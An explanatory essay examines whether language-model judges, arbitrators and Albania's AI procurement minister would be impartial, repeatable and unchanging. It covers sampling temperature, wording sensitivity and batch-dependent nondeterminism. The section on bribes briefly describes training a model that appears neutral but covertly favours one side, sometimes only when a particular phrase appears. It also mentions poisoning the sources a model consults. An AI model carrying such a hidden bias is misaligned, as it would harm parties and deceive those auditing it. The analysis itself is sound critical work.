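# Would AI decision-makers be impartial and unchanging? The claim tested against how language models behave

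## What a language-model decision-maker is, and five properties to keep apart

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, after which it can answer a question, draft a letter or, given the papers of a dispute, write a decision with reasons. ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. Some writers argue that these models would be better decision-makers than human judges, arbitrators and officials. They say a machine has no stake in the outcome, applies the same rule every time, does not change over the years, and can be inspected in a way that a human mind cannot.

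Those are separate claims, though a word like "objective" tends to cover all of them. A device can give the same answer every time and still favour one side, or favour nobody and give a different answer on every attempt. Which of these qualities a language model has depends a good deal on how it gets from the papers to a verdict, so this section begins with that process.

### From the papers to a verdict

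A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Software splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how the model then produces text. The model performs a long calculation on the whole sequence and gives every token in the vocabulary a score as a candidate to come next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software chooses one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation. A verdict of three hundred words takes several hundred rounds.

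Numbers called *weights* govern the calculation. Training adjusts them until the model is good at predicting how text continues, and they stay fixed afterward. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), which explains this to copyright lawyers, distinguishes the model from the procedure for choosing tokens. After the words "The dog barked at the", the weights may make "cat" more probable than "moon", but the procedure chooses which word appears.

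*Temperature* is the setting that controls how much chance enters that choice. If zᵢ is the score of candidate i and T is the temperature, the candidate's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case with four candidates, which score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1 the leading candidate has a probability of about 64 per cent. At 0.5 it has 87 per cent and at 2 it has 45, although the scores are the same throughout. The formula fails at exactly zero, where it would require division by zero, so software usually treats that setting as an instruction to take the likeliest token every time. Engineers call this greedy decoding. It is not always the best choice, because the text can become repetitive. Most models therefore leave some room for chance, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide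 for researchers, describes the trade: a higher temperature buys diversity at the cost of coherence.

Many models write out reasoning before they answer. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this reasoning is also a sequence of tokens. The software chooses these tokens one at a time in the same way, and each becomes part of the input for all the later ones. An opinion that happens to open with "The mark is consistent with a spill" is therefore likely to end differently from one that opens with "The mark is consistent with foot traffic".

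The *prompt* is all the text the model receives for one decision, both the operator's standing instructions and the case itself. The *decision system* is everything that produces the verdict: the model, its instructions, its settings, the software that runs it and any sources it may consult. The wider term is needed because a losing party's complaint is rarely about the weights alone. Lemley and Cooper note that commercial products put further software around the model, which may process the prompt before the model receives it or filter the output afterwards. Hydari and Iqbal add retrieved documents, stored memory and live databases, any of which can change the result while the weights stay the same.

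### One deposit dispute, three ways to settle it

In an invented case, a family with two small children leaves a rented flat in England after two years. The living-room carpet was new when they moved in, and a similar one costs £500. It now has a dark, flattened patch just inside the door. The landlord says somebody spilt something and wants the full £500 from the deposit. The tenant says this is what a carpet looks like after two years of people walking on it.

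Under the written rule, as the housing charity Shelter explains it to tenants, a landlord cannot keep any of the deposit for "fair wear and tear", which includes small scuffs on walls and worn flooring. But the Deposit Protection Service, which adjudicates disputes like this one, defines fair wear and tear in terms of reasonable use, and concedes that people can interpret "reasonable" differently depending on the property and who lives there. Its adjudicators weigh the length of the tenancy, the number and age of the occupiers and the original quality of the item, so two careful adjudicators could look at photographs of the patch and disagree.

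A more rigid rule might be that any mark that survives ordinary cleaning counts as damage. Everyone who applied it would get the same result, and the family would lose even if the tenant's account were entirely true, because wear from normal foot traffic does not wash out either.

The second way is a scoring formula, such as the one the Tenancy Deposit Scheme's *A guide to product lifespans* (2021) gives for items that need replacing. It multiplies the years left in the item's useful life by the replacement cost per year of useful life. The carpet has three of its five years left and costs £500 to replace, or £100 a year, so the tenant owes £300. Charging the full £500 would give the landlord a new carpet in exchange for a used one.

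The formula's result depends on how long the carpet is expected to last. The same guide gives a medium-quality carpet a life of five to eight years, and the tenant owes £375 if eight is used instead of five. The guide suggests the lower end for hallways and other places with heavy traffic, so somebody has to decide how much traffic a living-room doorway gets. The formula also can't determine whether the patch is damage. Both deposit schemes warn that the formula will not suit every case.

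The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions that logicians use to define a mechanical method. The method must consist of a finite number of exact instructions, reach its result in a finite number of steps, be something a person could carry out with pencil and paper, and require no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person. The £300 calculation meets all four. Deciding whether the patch is fair wear and tear does not meet the fourth. Here, a *fixed decision procedure* means a written rule or formula with inputs and steps specified in advance, so that anyone who applies it gets the same result. The cleaning rule and the apportionment formula both qualify, once the parties agree on what to put into them.

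The third way is to give a language model a prompt containing the legal standard, the inventory, both parties' statements and an instruction to decide. The model then produces a reasoned decision on the question that the formula leaves open. For example, it might reject the claim because two children make heavier wear normal and nobody has produced evidence of a spill. No one has to specify in advance how much children count, or what to do when the photographs are blurred. This is the attraction of a language model over a formula, and it comes from the same source as the difficulty that follows.

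### A fixed function of the text

A language model is, in one respect, as mechanical as the formula. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes the model as a fixed mathematical function that maps an input text to a probability distribution over output texts. The same input always yields the same distribution. With greedy decoding, it also yields the same output under ideal conditions, although small numerical differences on real servers can change the result.

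So a defender of AI adjudication who calls the model a fixed function is right. But the function takes *text* as its input, and the law of deposits is about carpets. Compare two openings for the case file:

- "The tenants, a family of four, lived in the flat for two years. There is a dark patch by the living-room door."
- "There is a dark patch by the living-room door of the flat, where the tenants, a family of four, lived for 24 months."

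A human adjudicator would call these the same case, but they are different inputs to the function, just as 7 and 12 are to a function on numbers. A function need not give two different inputs the same output.

In a close case, temperature zero can turn a small shift in the scores into a complete reversal of the verdict, as some invented scores show. Suppose the verdict comes down to one token, "tenant" or "landlord". On the first description the scores are 2.0 for the tenant and 1.6 for the landlord. On the second they are 1.7 and 1.9. At a temperature of 1, the tenant's chance of winning falls from about 60 per cent to about 45. At temperature zero, the tenant wins every time on the first description and loses every time on the second, even though the weights are the same and nothing in the process is random. If the scores had favoured the same party on both descriptions, temperature zero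 would have helped by giving the same verdict on every run.

The apportionment formula is immune to this because it uses only three numbers that somebody extracts from the text: cost, age and useful life. If t is the text, e(t) those numbers and g the arithmetic, the formula's answer is g(e(t)). Two texts that yield the same three numbers must therefore yield the same award, whatever g is. The model's answer is f(t), and nothing requires the model to reduce the text to those facts first. Whoever extracts the numbers for the formula may make a mistake, but it will be in one of three figures that both parties can see and contest.

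A language model can treat equivalent texts alike, and a useful one must do so much of the time, but neither its definition nor its training guarantees this. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) describes a model as a mapping from sequences of tokens to probabilities, and notes that training rewards matching the training data and does not enforce equal treatment of logically equivalent texts. A model learns any equal treatment it shows from regularities in that data. We need experiments to find out how far this learning goes, because we can't work it out from the definition.

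### Repeatability and impartiality

*Repeatability* means giving the same verdict each time the input is exactly the same. It comes in degrees. The model that favoured the tenant 60 per cent of the time would give the same verdict on two successive runs with a probability of 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 per cent, barely more than the 50 per cent chance that two coin tosses match.

Suppose a coin toss settles a dispute, so that the tenant keeps the money on heads and the landlord gets it on tails. The decision isn't repeatable, because a second toss could give a different result. But it is impartial in the sense that neither the tenant's nationality nor the landlord's expensive solicitor affects how the coin lands.

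It is also a bad way to decide the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) describes a parent who tosses a coin to decide which of two sons will receive an heirloom, after promising it to one of them several times. The toss is impartial between the sons, but it is wrong because it ignores the promise. Impartiality in this broad sense requires only that some consideration has no influence, not that the right considerations have any. The entry takes its analysis from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who holds that it makes sense to ask whether someone is impartial only if we specify towards which group and in what respect.

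*Impartiality* here means that a decision-maker's verdict does not depend on features of the parties or the presentation that the applicable rule treats as irrelevant. Under the deposit rules, the number of children in the flat is relevant because more wear is normal in a family home, so an impartial system may give different answers for a household of one and a household of four. The family's surname is irrelevant, so changing it from Clarke to Khan should not change the answer.

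If a machine replaced the coin and awarded the landlord the full claim in every case, it would be perfectly consistent. It would give the same ruling whether it received the same papers a hundred times, a reworded version, or the same case ten years later. But it would not be a just judge, because it would favour the landlord whatever the evidence.

Hooker argues in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?* that to apply a rule impartially is to be guided solely by the distinctions that the rule itself marks as relevant. Even a rule that favours somebody can be applied impartially, such as one that tells people to spend their own time on friends before strangers. By that test, the landlord machine applies the rule "the landlord wins" with complete impartiality. It is partial when judged by the rule it was supposed to apply, the one about fair wear and tear. Anyone who claims that an AI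 system is impartial therefore has to specify a rule, and it must be the one that the law or the parties chose, not whatever pattern the system happens to follow.

Real partiality is seldom so blatant. Hooker gives the case of Ivan, who must reward people in proportion to their contribution. "Contribution" is vague, so Ivan can reasonably rank strength above planning, but he does so because he likes strong people better than clever ones. Each of his decisions is defensible, yet his application of the rule as a whole is partial. "Fair wear and tear" is also vague, so an adjudicator could favour landlords for a whole career without making a single award that looked absurd from the papers in that case.

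### Wording consistency and the table of verdicts

*Wording consistency* means giving the same verdict when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) propose measuring it by running k paraphrases of a prompt with greedy decoding and taking the share of answers that match the most common one. If seven out of ten paraphrases of the carpet dispute produce a verdict for the tenant, the score is 0.7. Greedy decoding removes chance from the choice of tokens, so any remaining disagreement comes from the change in wording.

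The number of correct answers cannot replace this measure. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that two sets of answers can each be 50 per cent correct and still differ on every question. A system could decide 50 of the same 100 disputes correctly under each of two phrasings, yet reverse its decision in every dispute when the phrasing changes.

A table can be perfectly repeatable without wording consistency. Such a table could be a huge book listing every possible description of a deposit dispute, character by character, with a verdict beside each. Its compilers tossed a coin once for each entry and never changed the results. A clerk decides a case by finding the exact text and reading off the verdict, so the same text always gets the same answer. But adding a comma after "living-room door" sends the clerk to a different entry, where the verdict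 may be the opposite.

Nobody could print this book, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows, by Hydari and Iqbal's count, about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible texts of twenty tokens, the length of one short sentence. Even so, the book resembles a language model. Lemley and Cooper stress that a model does not store its answers the way a lookup table does, but add that researchers can rigorously relate its *behaviour* to a lookup table with an element of chance. At temperature zero, the element of chance disappears. The model then differs from the coin-tossed book in the quality of its entries, because training has made the verdicts for similar texts more alike, while the book's compilers left them to luck.

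The book fails the definition of impartiality because its verdicts depend on names. Changing "Clarke" to "Khan" in a particular case may change the result. Across all its pages, no surname does worse than any other, because the coin tosses were fair, but that is little comfort to a tenant who loses because of their name. Bias is error that leans in one direction on average, and noise is unwanted scatter between verdicts on the same case, so the book has plenty of noise but no bias.

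Wording can also depend on which party is writing. Letting agents write phrases such as "soiling beyond fair wear and tear to carpet adj. entrance", which most tenants would not use. A system that responds only to phrasing, with no information about which party is which, may in practice respond to which side had professional help.

### Immutability and auditability

*Immutability* means that the decision system stays the same over time, so that it decides a later case as it would have decided an earlier one. It is easy to confuse with repeatability, since both are about sameness. A clerk who applies a published scale of charges and receives a new scale every January is repeatable all year but not immutable. The coin is immutable but not repeatable, because its odds stay the same for decades but no two tosses can be relied on to agree.

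For a language model, the question has to cover the whole decision system. Lemley and Cooper call a trained model fixed only at the moment of use, because its developer can change the weights by training it further. An operator can also change the decisions without changing the weights, by adding a line to the standing instructions such as "where the evidence is balanced, find for the tenant". If that line were added at the end of March, the family with the carpet would do better in April than in March, with the same model and the same case papers.

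*Auditability* is an outsider's ability to establish what decided a case, why, and whether similar cases get similar verdicts. The landlord machine is highly auditable because its rule is short and anyone can check it against the record, but an auditable system can still be disgraceful. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar point about procedural regularity, which means that an authority announces its rules and applies them consistently in every case. The paper treats procedural regularity as worth having but not as assurance that the rules are good.

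If the book of verdicts is left open on a library table, any citizen can find the line that decided the carpet dispute. But the compilers chose that line by a coin toss, so there is no further reason to find. Kroll and colleagues see a related problem with publishing the source code of systems that learn from data, because the code reveals the learning method but not the resulting rule. Publishing the weights discloses more, since they contain whatever the model learned. But Lemley and Cooper report that even the people who build these models typically do not know precisely what information the weights retain, or where.

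Disclosure also leaves open a doubt that Kroll and colleagues raise about automated decisions in general. A person may accept that the published rule is the official one and still wonder whether it was used to decide their own case. To check, the family who lost £300 would need a record, from a source other than the landlord, of which model, instructions and text produced the verdict.

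## The argument that AI decision-makers would be impartial and unchanging

The case for AI decision-makers rests on five premises. Few writers hold all of them.

1. A model has no stake in the outcome and takes no bribes, so it is impartial.
2. A single model that decides every case treats like cases alike.
3. Engineers can store and copy a model's weights exactly, so the judge does not change.
4. Outsiders can inspect the whole mechanism and run it again, so it is auditable.
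5. A judge need not be right, so long as people can predict the rulings.

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, comes closest to using all five. His essay *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, published in January 2026 by the crypto arm of the venture capital firm a16z, also proposes much of the record that the family with the carpet lacked. Before any dispute begins, a public ledger would show which model and instructions will decide it. Hall advises technology companies and blockchain protocols, some of which might profit from such a scheme.

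### Hall's committed model

A prediction market sells contracts on future events. A contract might pay a dollar if a certain candidate wins an election and nothing otherwise, so its price estimates the candidate's chances. Somebody has to rule on what happened, and Hall considers this one of the biggest obstacles to the growth of these markets. Traders had put more than $6 million into contracts on Venezuela's presidential election when the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner and the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. "Official information" pointed to Maduro, but a "consensus of credible reporting" pointed to his opponent.

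On some prediction markets, holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on disputed contracts, and large holders may have bet on the contract they are judging. One market, on whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit to an event, attracted over $200 million. It first resolved to "Yes", matching how the BBC and other outlets had described his clothes. Then token holders disputed the result, and it flipped to "No".

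Hall would replace the voters with a language model. The person who creates a contract writes the criteria in ordinary language, then specifies the timestamped model version, the exact prompt and the sources the model may consult. The creator records all this on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter. Traders read the specification before they bet, and anyone who dislikes it stays out. After the event, the model runs with the recorded prompt and consults the permitted sources, and its ruling determines who gets paid.

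Hall wants four properties from any such mechanism. The first is resistance to manipulation. Someone allegedly edited an online map that was due to settle a contract on territory in Ukraine, and Hall argues that a major model's output is much harder to tamper with than a map. The second is reasonable accuracy, which Hall supports mainly by pointing to the rapid improvement of reasoning models. The third is ex ante transparency, which means that traders should know how the contract will be resolved before they bet. The fourth is credible neutrality, which means that traders need to believe the mechanism favours no particular trader or outcome. The model's lack of tokens matters most for this last property.

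The essay acknowledges several limits. A model may misread an article, invent a fact or apply the criteria inconsistently. An adversary could plant stories in the sources it consults, which would be expensive with a major newspaper but perhaps feasible with a small site. Someone with enough money and patience could also corrupt the training data. If every market uses its own model and prompt, traders will find contracts hard to compare and each contract will attract less money.

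Hall therefore recommends starting with low-stakes contracts, converging on well-tested defaults and keeping people in charge of the rules, including which models to trust and what to do when a model gives an obviously wrong answer. That last power is a large one, because a trader who has just lost a lot of money will usually think the answer was obviously wrong, and whoever hears the complaint is in much the same position as the token holders were. The contract could make the ruling final in advance, but that would also prevent anyone from correcting obviously wrong answers.

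### No stake and no bribes

Hall's model "can't be bribed", and Ozzie Gooen makes a similar claim about whole institutions in *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*. Gooen imagines trying to keep a team of twenty people at 99.99 per cent integrity, with nobody accepting bribes or intentionally deceiving. If any one member's lapse counts as a failure and lapses are independent, each member's chance of lapsing can be only about 1 in 200,000. Gooen thinks human oversight could not realistically achieve this but well-designed AI systems might. He suggests that governments could one day require "99.999% resistance to bribes or manipulation" from AI companies. These figures are aspirations, and Gooen has not measured the integrity of any system.

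Gooen's examples, though, are systems that watch politicians and executives for misconduct, advise them, or have to approve a sensitive action alongside a person. In the discussion below the post, Gooen describes this as "augmenting" existing structures and recommends against replacing top executives with AI any time soon. This is easier to defend than letting a model make the decisions itself, because a monitor that catches half the bribes is better than no monitor, even if it judges everything else poorly.

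The premise about bribes doesn't establish impartiality, because self-interest is only one cause of bias, and a machine without it may still have the others. A bathroom scale can read two kilos heavy without gaining anything from the error. Similarly, a model that learned about tenancies from text written mostly by letting agents might lean towards landlords, even with nothing to gain from favouring them.

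The people who choose the model, write its instructions and supply its documents also keep their own interests. Someone who can't alter the model's weights can try to bribe any of them.

A commenter on Gooen's post went further, arguing that it would not be particularly hard to train a neural network that appears neutral but subtly favours one outcome, by manipulating the training data or the reward used in training. Nobody would find the manipulation by reading the code, because the network's behaviour is determined by a mass of inscrutable numbers. Corrupt officials could then hide behind a "fair algorithm". The commenter thought accidental biases were even more likely. Gooen agreed that people could use such systems badly but replied that good designs are also possible. That reply does not explain how an outsider would tell good designs from bad ones.

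Hall's essay suggests two replies, though Hall was not answering this commenter. First, anyone who corrupts the training data has to act long before the contract exists, at considerable cost and with no certainty of a payoff. Second, markets can build a track record on small contracts, and traders who distrust a model can refuse to bet on its rulings.

The timing reply works well against someone who wants to win a single bet, since a saboteur could hardly have foreseen a market on Zelensky's suit. It is much weaker when the same parties keep bringing the same kind of case. A large, established construction company that bids for public roads every year already knows what sort of decision it will want in three years, and a slight bias towards such bidders would benefit it repeatedly. A track record helps against a general bias, but it helps less if the model favours a bidder only when the bid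 documents contain some unusual phrase, since thousands of test cases without the phrase would look perfectly fair.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government has promised more than any of these writers. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, a virtual assistant, would become minister for public procurement, which is how the state chooses its suppliers. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a briefing from the law firm Akin Gump, describes the job as assessing each bid "independently and objectively". According to the Tirana Times, Rama said that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism and would deliver tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

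The president's decree gave Rama direct responsibility for Diella, so a politician answers for the minister described as incorruptible. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told the German broadcaster DW that an AI minister has no basis in Albania's constitution, because a minister is a physical person who is accountable to citizens.

AI does not yet decide Albanian tenders, and the timetable has slipped. Rama had earlier aimed to have a system ready by the end of 2026 that would run 95 per cent of the process without human contact (A2 CNN, *From zero capacity, procurement with 360-degree artificial intelligence*, 2025). By July 2026, he expected a first test in 2027 and possible use from 2028 (Gazeta Tema, *AI procurement system could be tested next year, PM says*, 2026). The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has given autumn 2027 as the goal for bringing AI into procurement (Media and Information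 Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*).

In November 2026 Rama said that the government was ready to start building the new system. According to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the Media and Information Agency's publication of the speech, Diella would assemble a file on each company from more than forty public registers, so that bidders need not collect the paperwork themselves. Diella would also supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. Kokonozi (2026) reported for the public broadcaster, in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, that a second virtual assistant, "Gjoni", will soon join Diella.

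People are to keep the final decision. The news site Periskopi quoted Prime Minister Rama saying so in October 2025, only weeks after the promise of a minister immune to favouritism. In a speech on the thirtieth anniversary of Albanian public procurement, published by the Albanian Government, Rama answered sceptics who say that people can manipulate algorithms too. He said that every step would be "fully auditable", that anyone could review the process manually, and that the competent commission would decide based on the information Diella provides. The safeguard depends on that information, so if the system tends to leave out one bidder's strengths, an honest commission may sign an unfair award.

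Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. By August, prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director, but nobody had been indicted. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted the irony on Diella's first anniversary. The allegations are not evidence that anyone has tampered with Diella, but if they are true, the people best placed to tamper with it were willing to break the rules for money.

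### An arbitrator's signature

The American Arbitration Association, which administers private dispute resolution in the United States, already uses an AI arbitrator and claims far less for it. Its *AI Arbitrator* page limits the service to two-party construction and commercial disputes that can be decided on documents alone, and both parties must agree to use it.

The parties file their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The software summarises them, and the parties check the summaries and comment on an overview of the case. The software then analyses the key issues for a human arbitrator, who can give feedback. It also drafts an award, which the arbitrator reviews, changes where necessary and issues in its final version. The association advertises savings of 35 to 45 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time.

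The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA AI Arbitrator*, a statement from June 2026, says that AI lacks the lived legal judgment, professional responsibility and institutional accountability of a human arbitrator. The association argues for AI on the grounds of cost, speed and organisation, and does not claim that it would be fairer than a human. It says that human judgment gives the process its legitimacy.

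This makes the service a poor test of the five premises. If arbitrators nearly always sign the draft, the model is in effect deciding the cases, but if they often rewrite it, the parties are getting the judgment of whichever arbitrator they were assigned. The parties cannot tell which is happening because they never see the draft or the analysis of the issues.

### One judge for every case

Two tenants with identical carpet damage may get different awards because different adjudicators decide their cases. Replacing all the adjudicators with one model seems like an obvious solution, and the variation among human judges is the best reason to do so. Robert Buckland, a former British justice secretary, reports that proponents believe AI judges would "strictly follow precedents" and keep out individual judges' preferences. Gooen expects the consistency of well-designed systems to stabilize decisions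 that now depend on individual leaders with unchecked biases.

A single model puts every case through the same calculation. But cases that are alike can be described differently, as the carpet was in the two descriptions, and the same weights may then give different verdicts. The weights also don't come with a list of the differences between cases that the model ignores.

Hall's scheme does not require every market to use the same model as its judge. Two markets could sell contracts on the same election, commit to different models and pay out on opposite results, even though each followed its published procedure. Hall treats this variety mainly as a problem because it splits traders' money across markets. For a trader who lost on one market but would have won on the other, it is also a failure to treat like cases alike.

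Standardising on one model would solve that but remove a safeguard. The commenter on Gooen's post observed that human decisions are spread over many people, which limits the damage one flawed person can do. If one adjudicator in two hundred favours landlords and the caseload is shared equally, half a per cent of tenants get that adjudicator, and they will probably get a different one on appeal. If the only model favours landlords, it decides every tenant's case, and an appeal to the same model may repeat the mistake.

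Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders raise a related worry about power in Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). They accept that independent judges may choose AI tools for their own work, but are concerned about a large technology company running one dominant product for a whole judiciary. Their concern is a reason to use several models, even though equal treatment favors using the same one in every courtroom. Hall would let people experiment first and converge on defaults later, to get some of the benefits of both approaches.

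### A judge that engineers can copy

The premise about copying is true of a model's weights, which are numbers in a file. A copy made ten years from now can match the original exactly, whereas a court cannot copy a retiring judge. Some writers on the long-term future go further and argue that AI could preserve an institution's values for very long periods.

The model file stays the same, but the decision system includes more than the file. Hall allows the model to consult outside sources when it rules, and sources change. One contract on a US government shutdown depended on when the website of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal personnel agency, showed that the shutdown had ended. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website did not change until the 13th, and traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. A model told to rely on that website would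 have made the same mistake, even though its weights had not changed. With a wider choice of sources, it might have got the date right, but its ruling would then have depended on what those sources contained on the day it ran.

Recording a model's name also does not secure the model. Hall says that the weights are fixed when the contract's creator commits to a version, but the blockchain entry fixes only the text of the specification. The weights of a commercial model sit on the developer's servers, and the developer may withdraw the model before the contract falls due. If anyone can download a model's weights, the creator could do better by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that in practice changes if any number in the file changes. Somebody would still have to keep the file and the means to run it.

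### A mechanism open to inspection

Hall says that traders can see and audit the whole mechanism before they place a bet. Gooen proposes AI systems that are transparent by design and open to constant monitoring, and says that few human leaders would consent to surveillance around the clock. This argument has some merit. An auditor can test a model on ten thousand invented tenancy disputes overnight, which no human adjudicator would accept, and the model will not get tired or behave better because it recognises the auditor's face.

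But people can see a mechanism without understanding it. A trader who has read Hall's specification knows which model will rule, what instructions it will be given and which sources it will use, but can't tell from this how it will rule on a disputed election. Seeing the weights would help little, since Lemley and Cooper report that even the people who build models cannot fully read their weights. Running the model again may confirm that the recorded verdict came from the recorded input, but it can't show that the verdict was fair.

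A promise that every step will be auditable is hard to assess without knowing what the steps are. When DW looked into Diella after its appointment, the government had given no details of its training data, code or human supervision. In August 2026, IntelliNews reported that the government still had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

### Predictable rather than right

Hall argues that traders can allow for the mistakes models make: "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." For a bet, this is a good argument. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if a model rules that a treaty took effect by June, and the treaty has a 60 per cent chance of doing so. The model always rules correctly if the treaty takes effect, but if it does not, the model has a one in ten chance of wrongly ruling that it did. The probability that the contract pays out is therefore 0.6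 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 64 per cent. Traders who know this will pay about 64 cents, so on average the error costs neither side anything.

They can also work backwards from 64 to 60 if they know the error rate. If they don't, the price mixes the chance of the event with guesses about how the referee will rule, which is Hall's complaint at the start of the essay. So the argument depends on the errors being known as well as stable, and a short track record on easy contracts may not be enough to establish a model's error rate.

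It also requires that people be free to walk away. A tenant who learns that the model deciding their case leans towards landlords cannot walk away from the verdict or pay less to make up for the bias.

Jack Kieffaber's *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (2025) makes the case for predictability in law to textualists, who hold that judges should apply the words of a statute rather than look for the purposes behind it. The article imagines a new republic in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state language model called Judge.AI applies them. Citizens can ask whether something they are thinking of doing is legal, and Judge.AI is bound by its answer if they go ahead and are prosecuted. Kieffaber argues that predictability is the real aim behind all the reasons textualists give for their method, and that nothing would be more predictable than Judge.AI, so they ought to regard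 this republic as a utopia.

Kieffaber asks readers to assume that the machine works, is perfectly neutral, and interprets words with perfect accuracy. These assumptions are legitimate in a thought experiment about what textualists value, but they mean that the article offers no evidence about actual models, even though it opens by asserting that machines will replace judges.

The argument also depends more on the stipulation of accuracy than Kieffaber's account of predictability suggests. The article defines predictability as a function in which every input has an output, so that people can deduce results instead of extrapolating from past ones. A despot who always rules in his own interest is not predictable in this sense, because his whims may change. But the book of verdicts decided by coin toss is predictable, because its verdicts are fixed and any citizen can look them up before acting.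 A textualist who would refuse to live under that book wants something besides predictability, presumably that the verdicts follow from the words of the statute.

A binding answer in advance would still be very useful, even from an imperfect machine. The family in the flat could have asked about the doorway in their first month, learned that a worn patch would cost them £300, and bought a rug. The American Arbitration Association already sells a loosely similar service, the Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a simulated, non-binding decision for planning purposes.

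The citizen and the prosecutor describe the same act in different words. Somebody who asks whether it is legal to "clear some branches overhanging my garden" may later be charged with "destroying a neighbour's tree". Judge.AI would recognise that these are the same act, because Kieffaber stipulates that it interprets words perfectly. A real model's promise to the citizen is only as reliable as its ability to recognise the same act in both descriptions.

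## Whether the same case gets the same verdict twice

Language models sometimes give different verdicts when they receive exactly the same case papers twice, an easier test than recognising one act in two descriptions. One reason is that operators deliberately allow some randomness in the choice of tokens. The other is rounding in the model's arithmetic, which can change a verdict even when the operator has turned that randomness off.

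### Chance in the choice of words

Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 decides the carpet dispute for the tenant with a probability of 0.52 and for the landlord with a probability of 0.48. The probability that two runs give different verdicts is 2 × 0.52 × 0.48, or about 50 per cent. If the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, it is 2 × 0.98 × 0.02, or about 4 per cent. The same model at the same settings can therefore be nearly random in one dispute and quite consistent in another, so any overall figure for repeatability depends heavily on which cases the testers chose.

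Running a case several times and taking the majority verdict helps least in close cases, where verdicts vary most. The majority verdict favours the tenant 99.9 per cent of the time with three runs of the clear case, but only about 55 per cent of the time even with eleven runs of the close case.

Random variation also gives an advantage to whoever controls the number of runs. If a landlord has a 48 per cent chance of winning on each run and can submit the papers three times, he has an 86 per cent chance of getting at least one favourable verdict to show the tenant. Hall's public record of the model and prompt would also have to fix the number of runs.

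Operators can set the temperature to zero on models that allow it, or keep some randomness but record and reuse the seed, a number that makes the software repeat the same sequence of "random" choices. Either method would give the same case the same verdict if the model's scores were identical on every run, but on real servers they often aren't.

### How other people's traffic can change a verdict

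*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits might have to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1230 + 4, it gets 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding the other 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240.

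A language model performs a huge number of such sums for every token. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, and its software arranges the additions to suit the batch size. Each processor can work through a whole sum alone when there are many requests, but when there are few, it may be faster to split one long sum among several processors and combine their partial totals. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so their requests affect the order of the additions, which affects the rounding and therefore the scores.

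Thinking Machines Lab rejects the explanation engineers often give for why a language model's answers vary, which is that processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. It ran the same multiplication on the same data 1,000 times and got the same result every time. A server would also give identical answers if it received an identical set of requests from all its users, but the tenant controls only one of those requests.

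Most of these rounding differences are harmless. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models repeatedly alongside varying sets of other requests and measured how much each token's probability changed. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted significantly, while those near 0 or 1 moved much less. At temperature zero, a shift changes the text only if it reverses the order of the two most likely tokens, which is mainly a risk when their probabilities are nearly equal.

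Once one token differs, the rest of the text can change too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but soon after the first difference they had little in common.

Thinking Machines Lab measured how much text can vary in this way by giving a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab replaced the relevant routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

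Both birthplaces are correct, so different text does not necessarily mean a different verdict. The experiment shows what causes the variation and that engineers can remove it, but does not estimate how many litigants the variation would affect.

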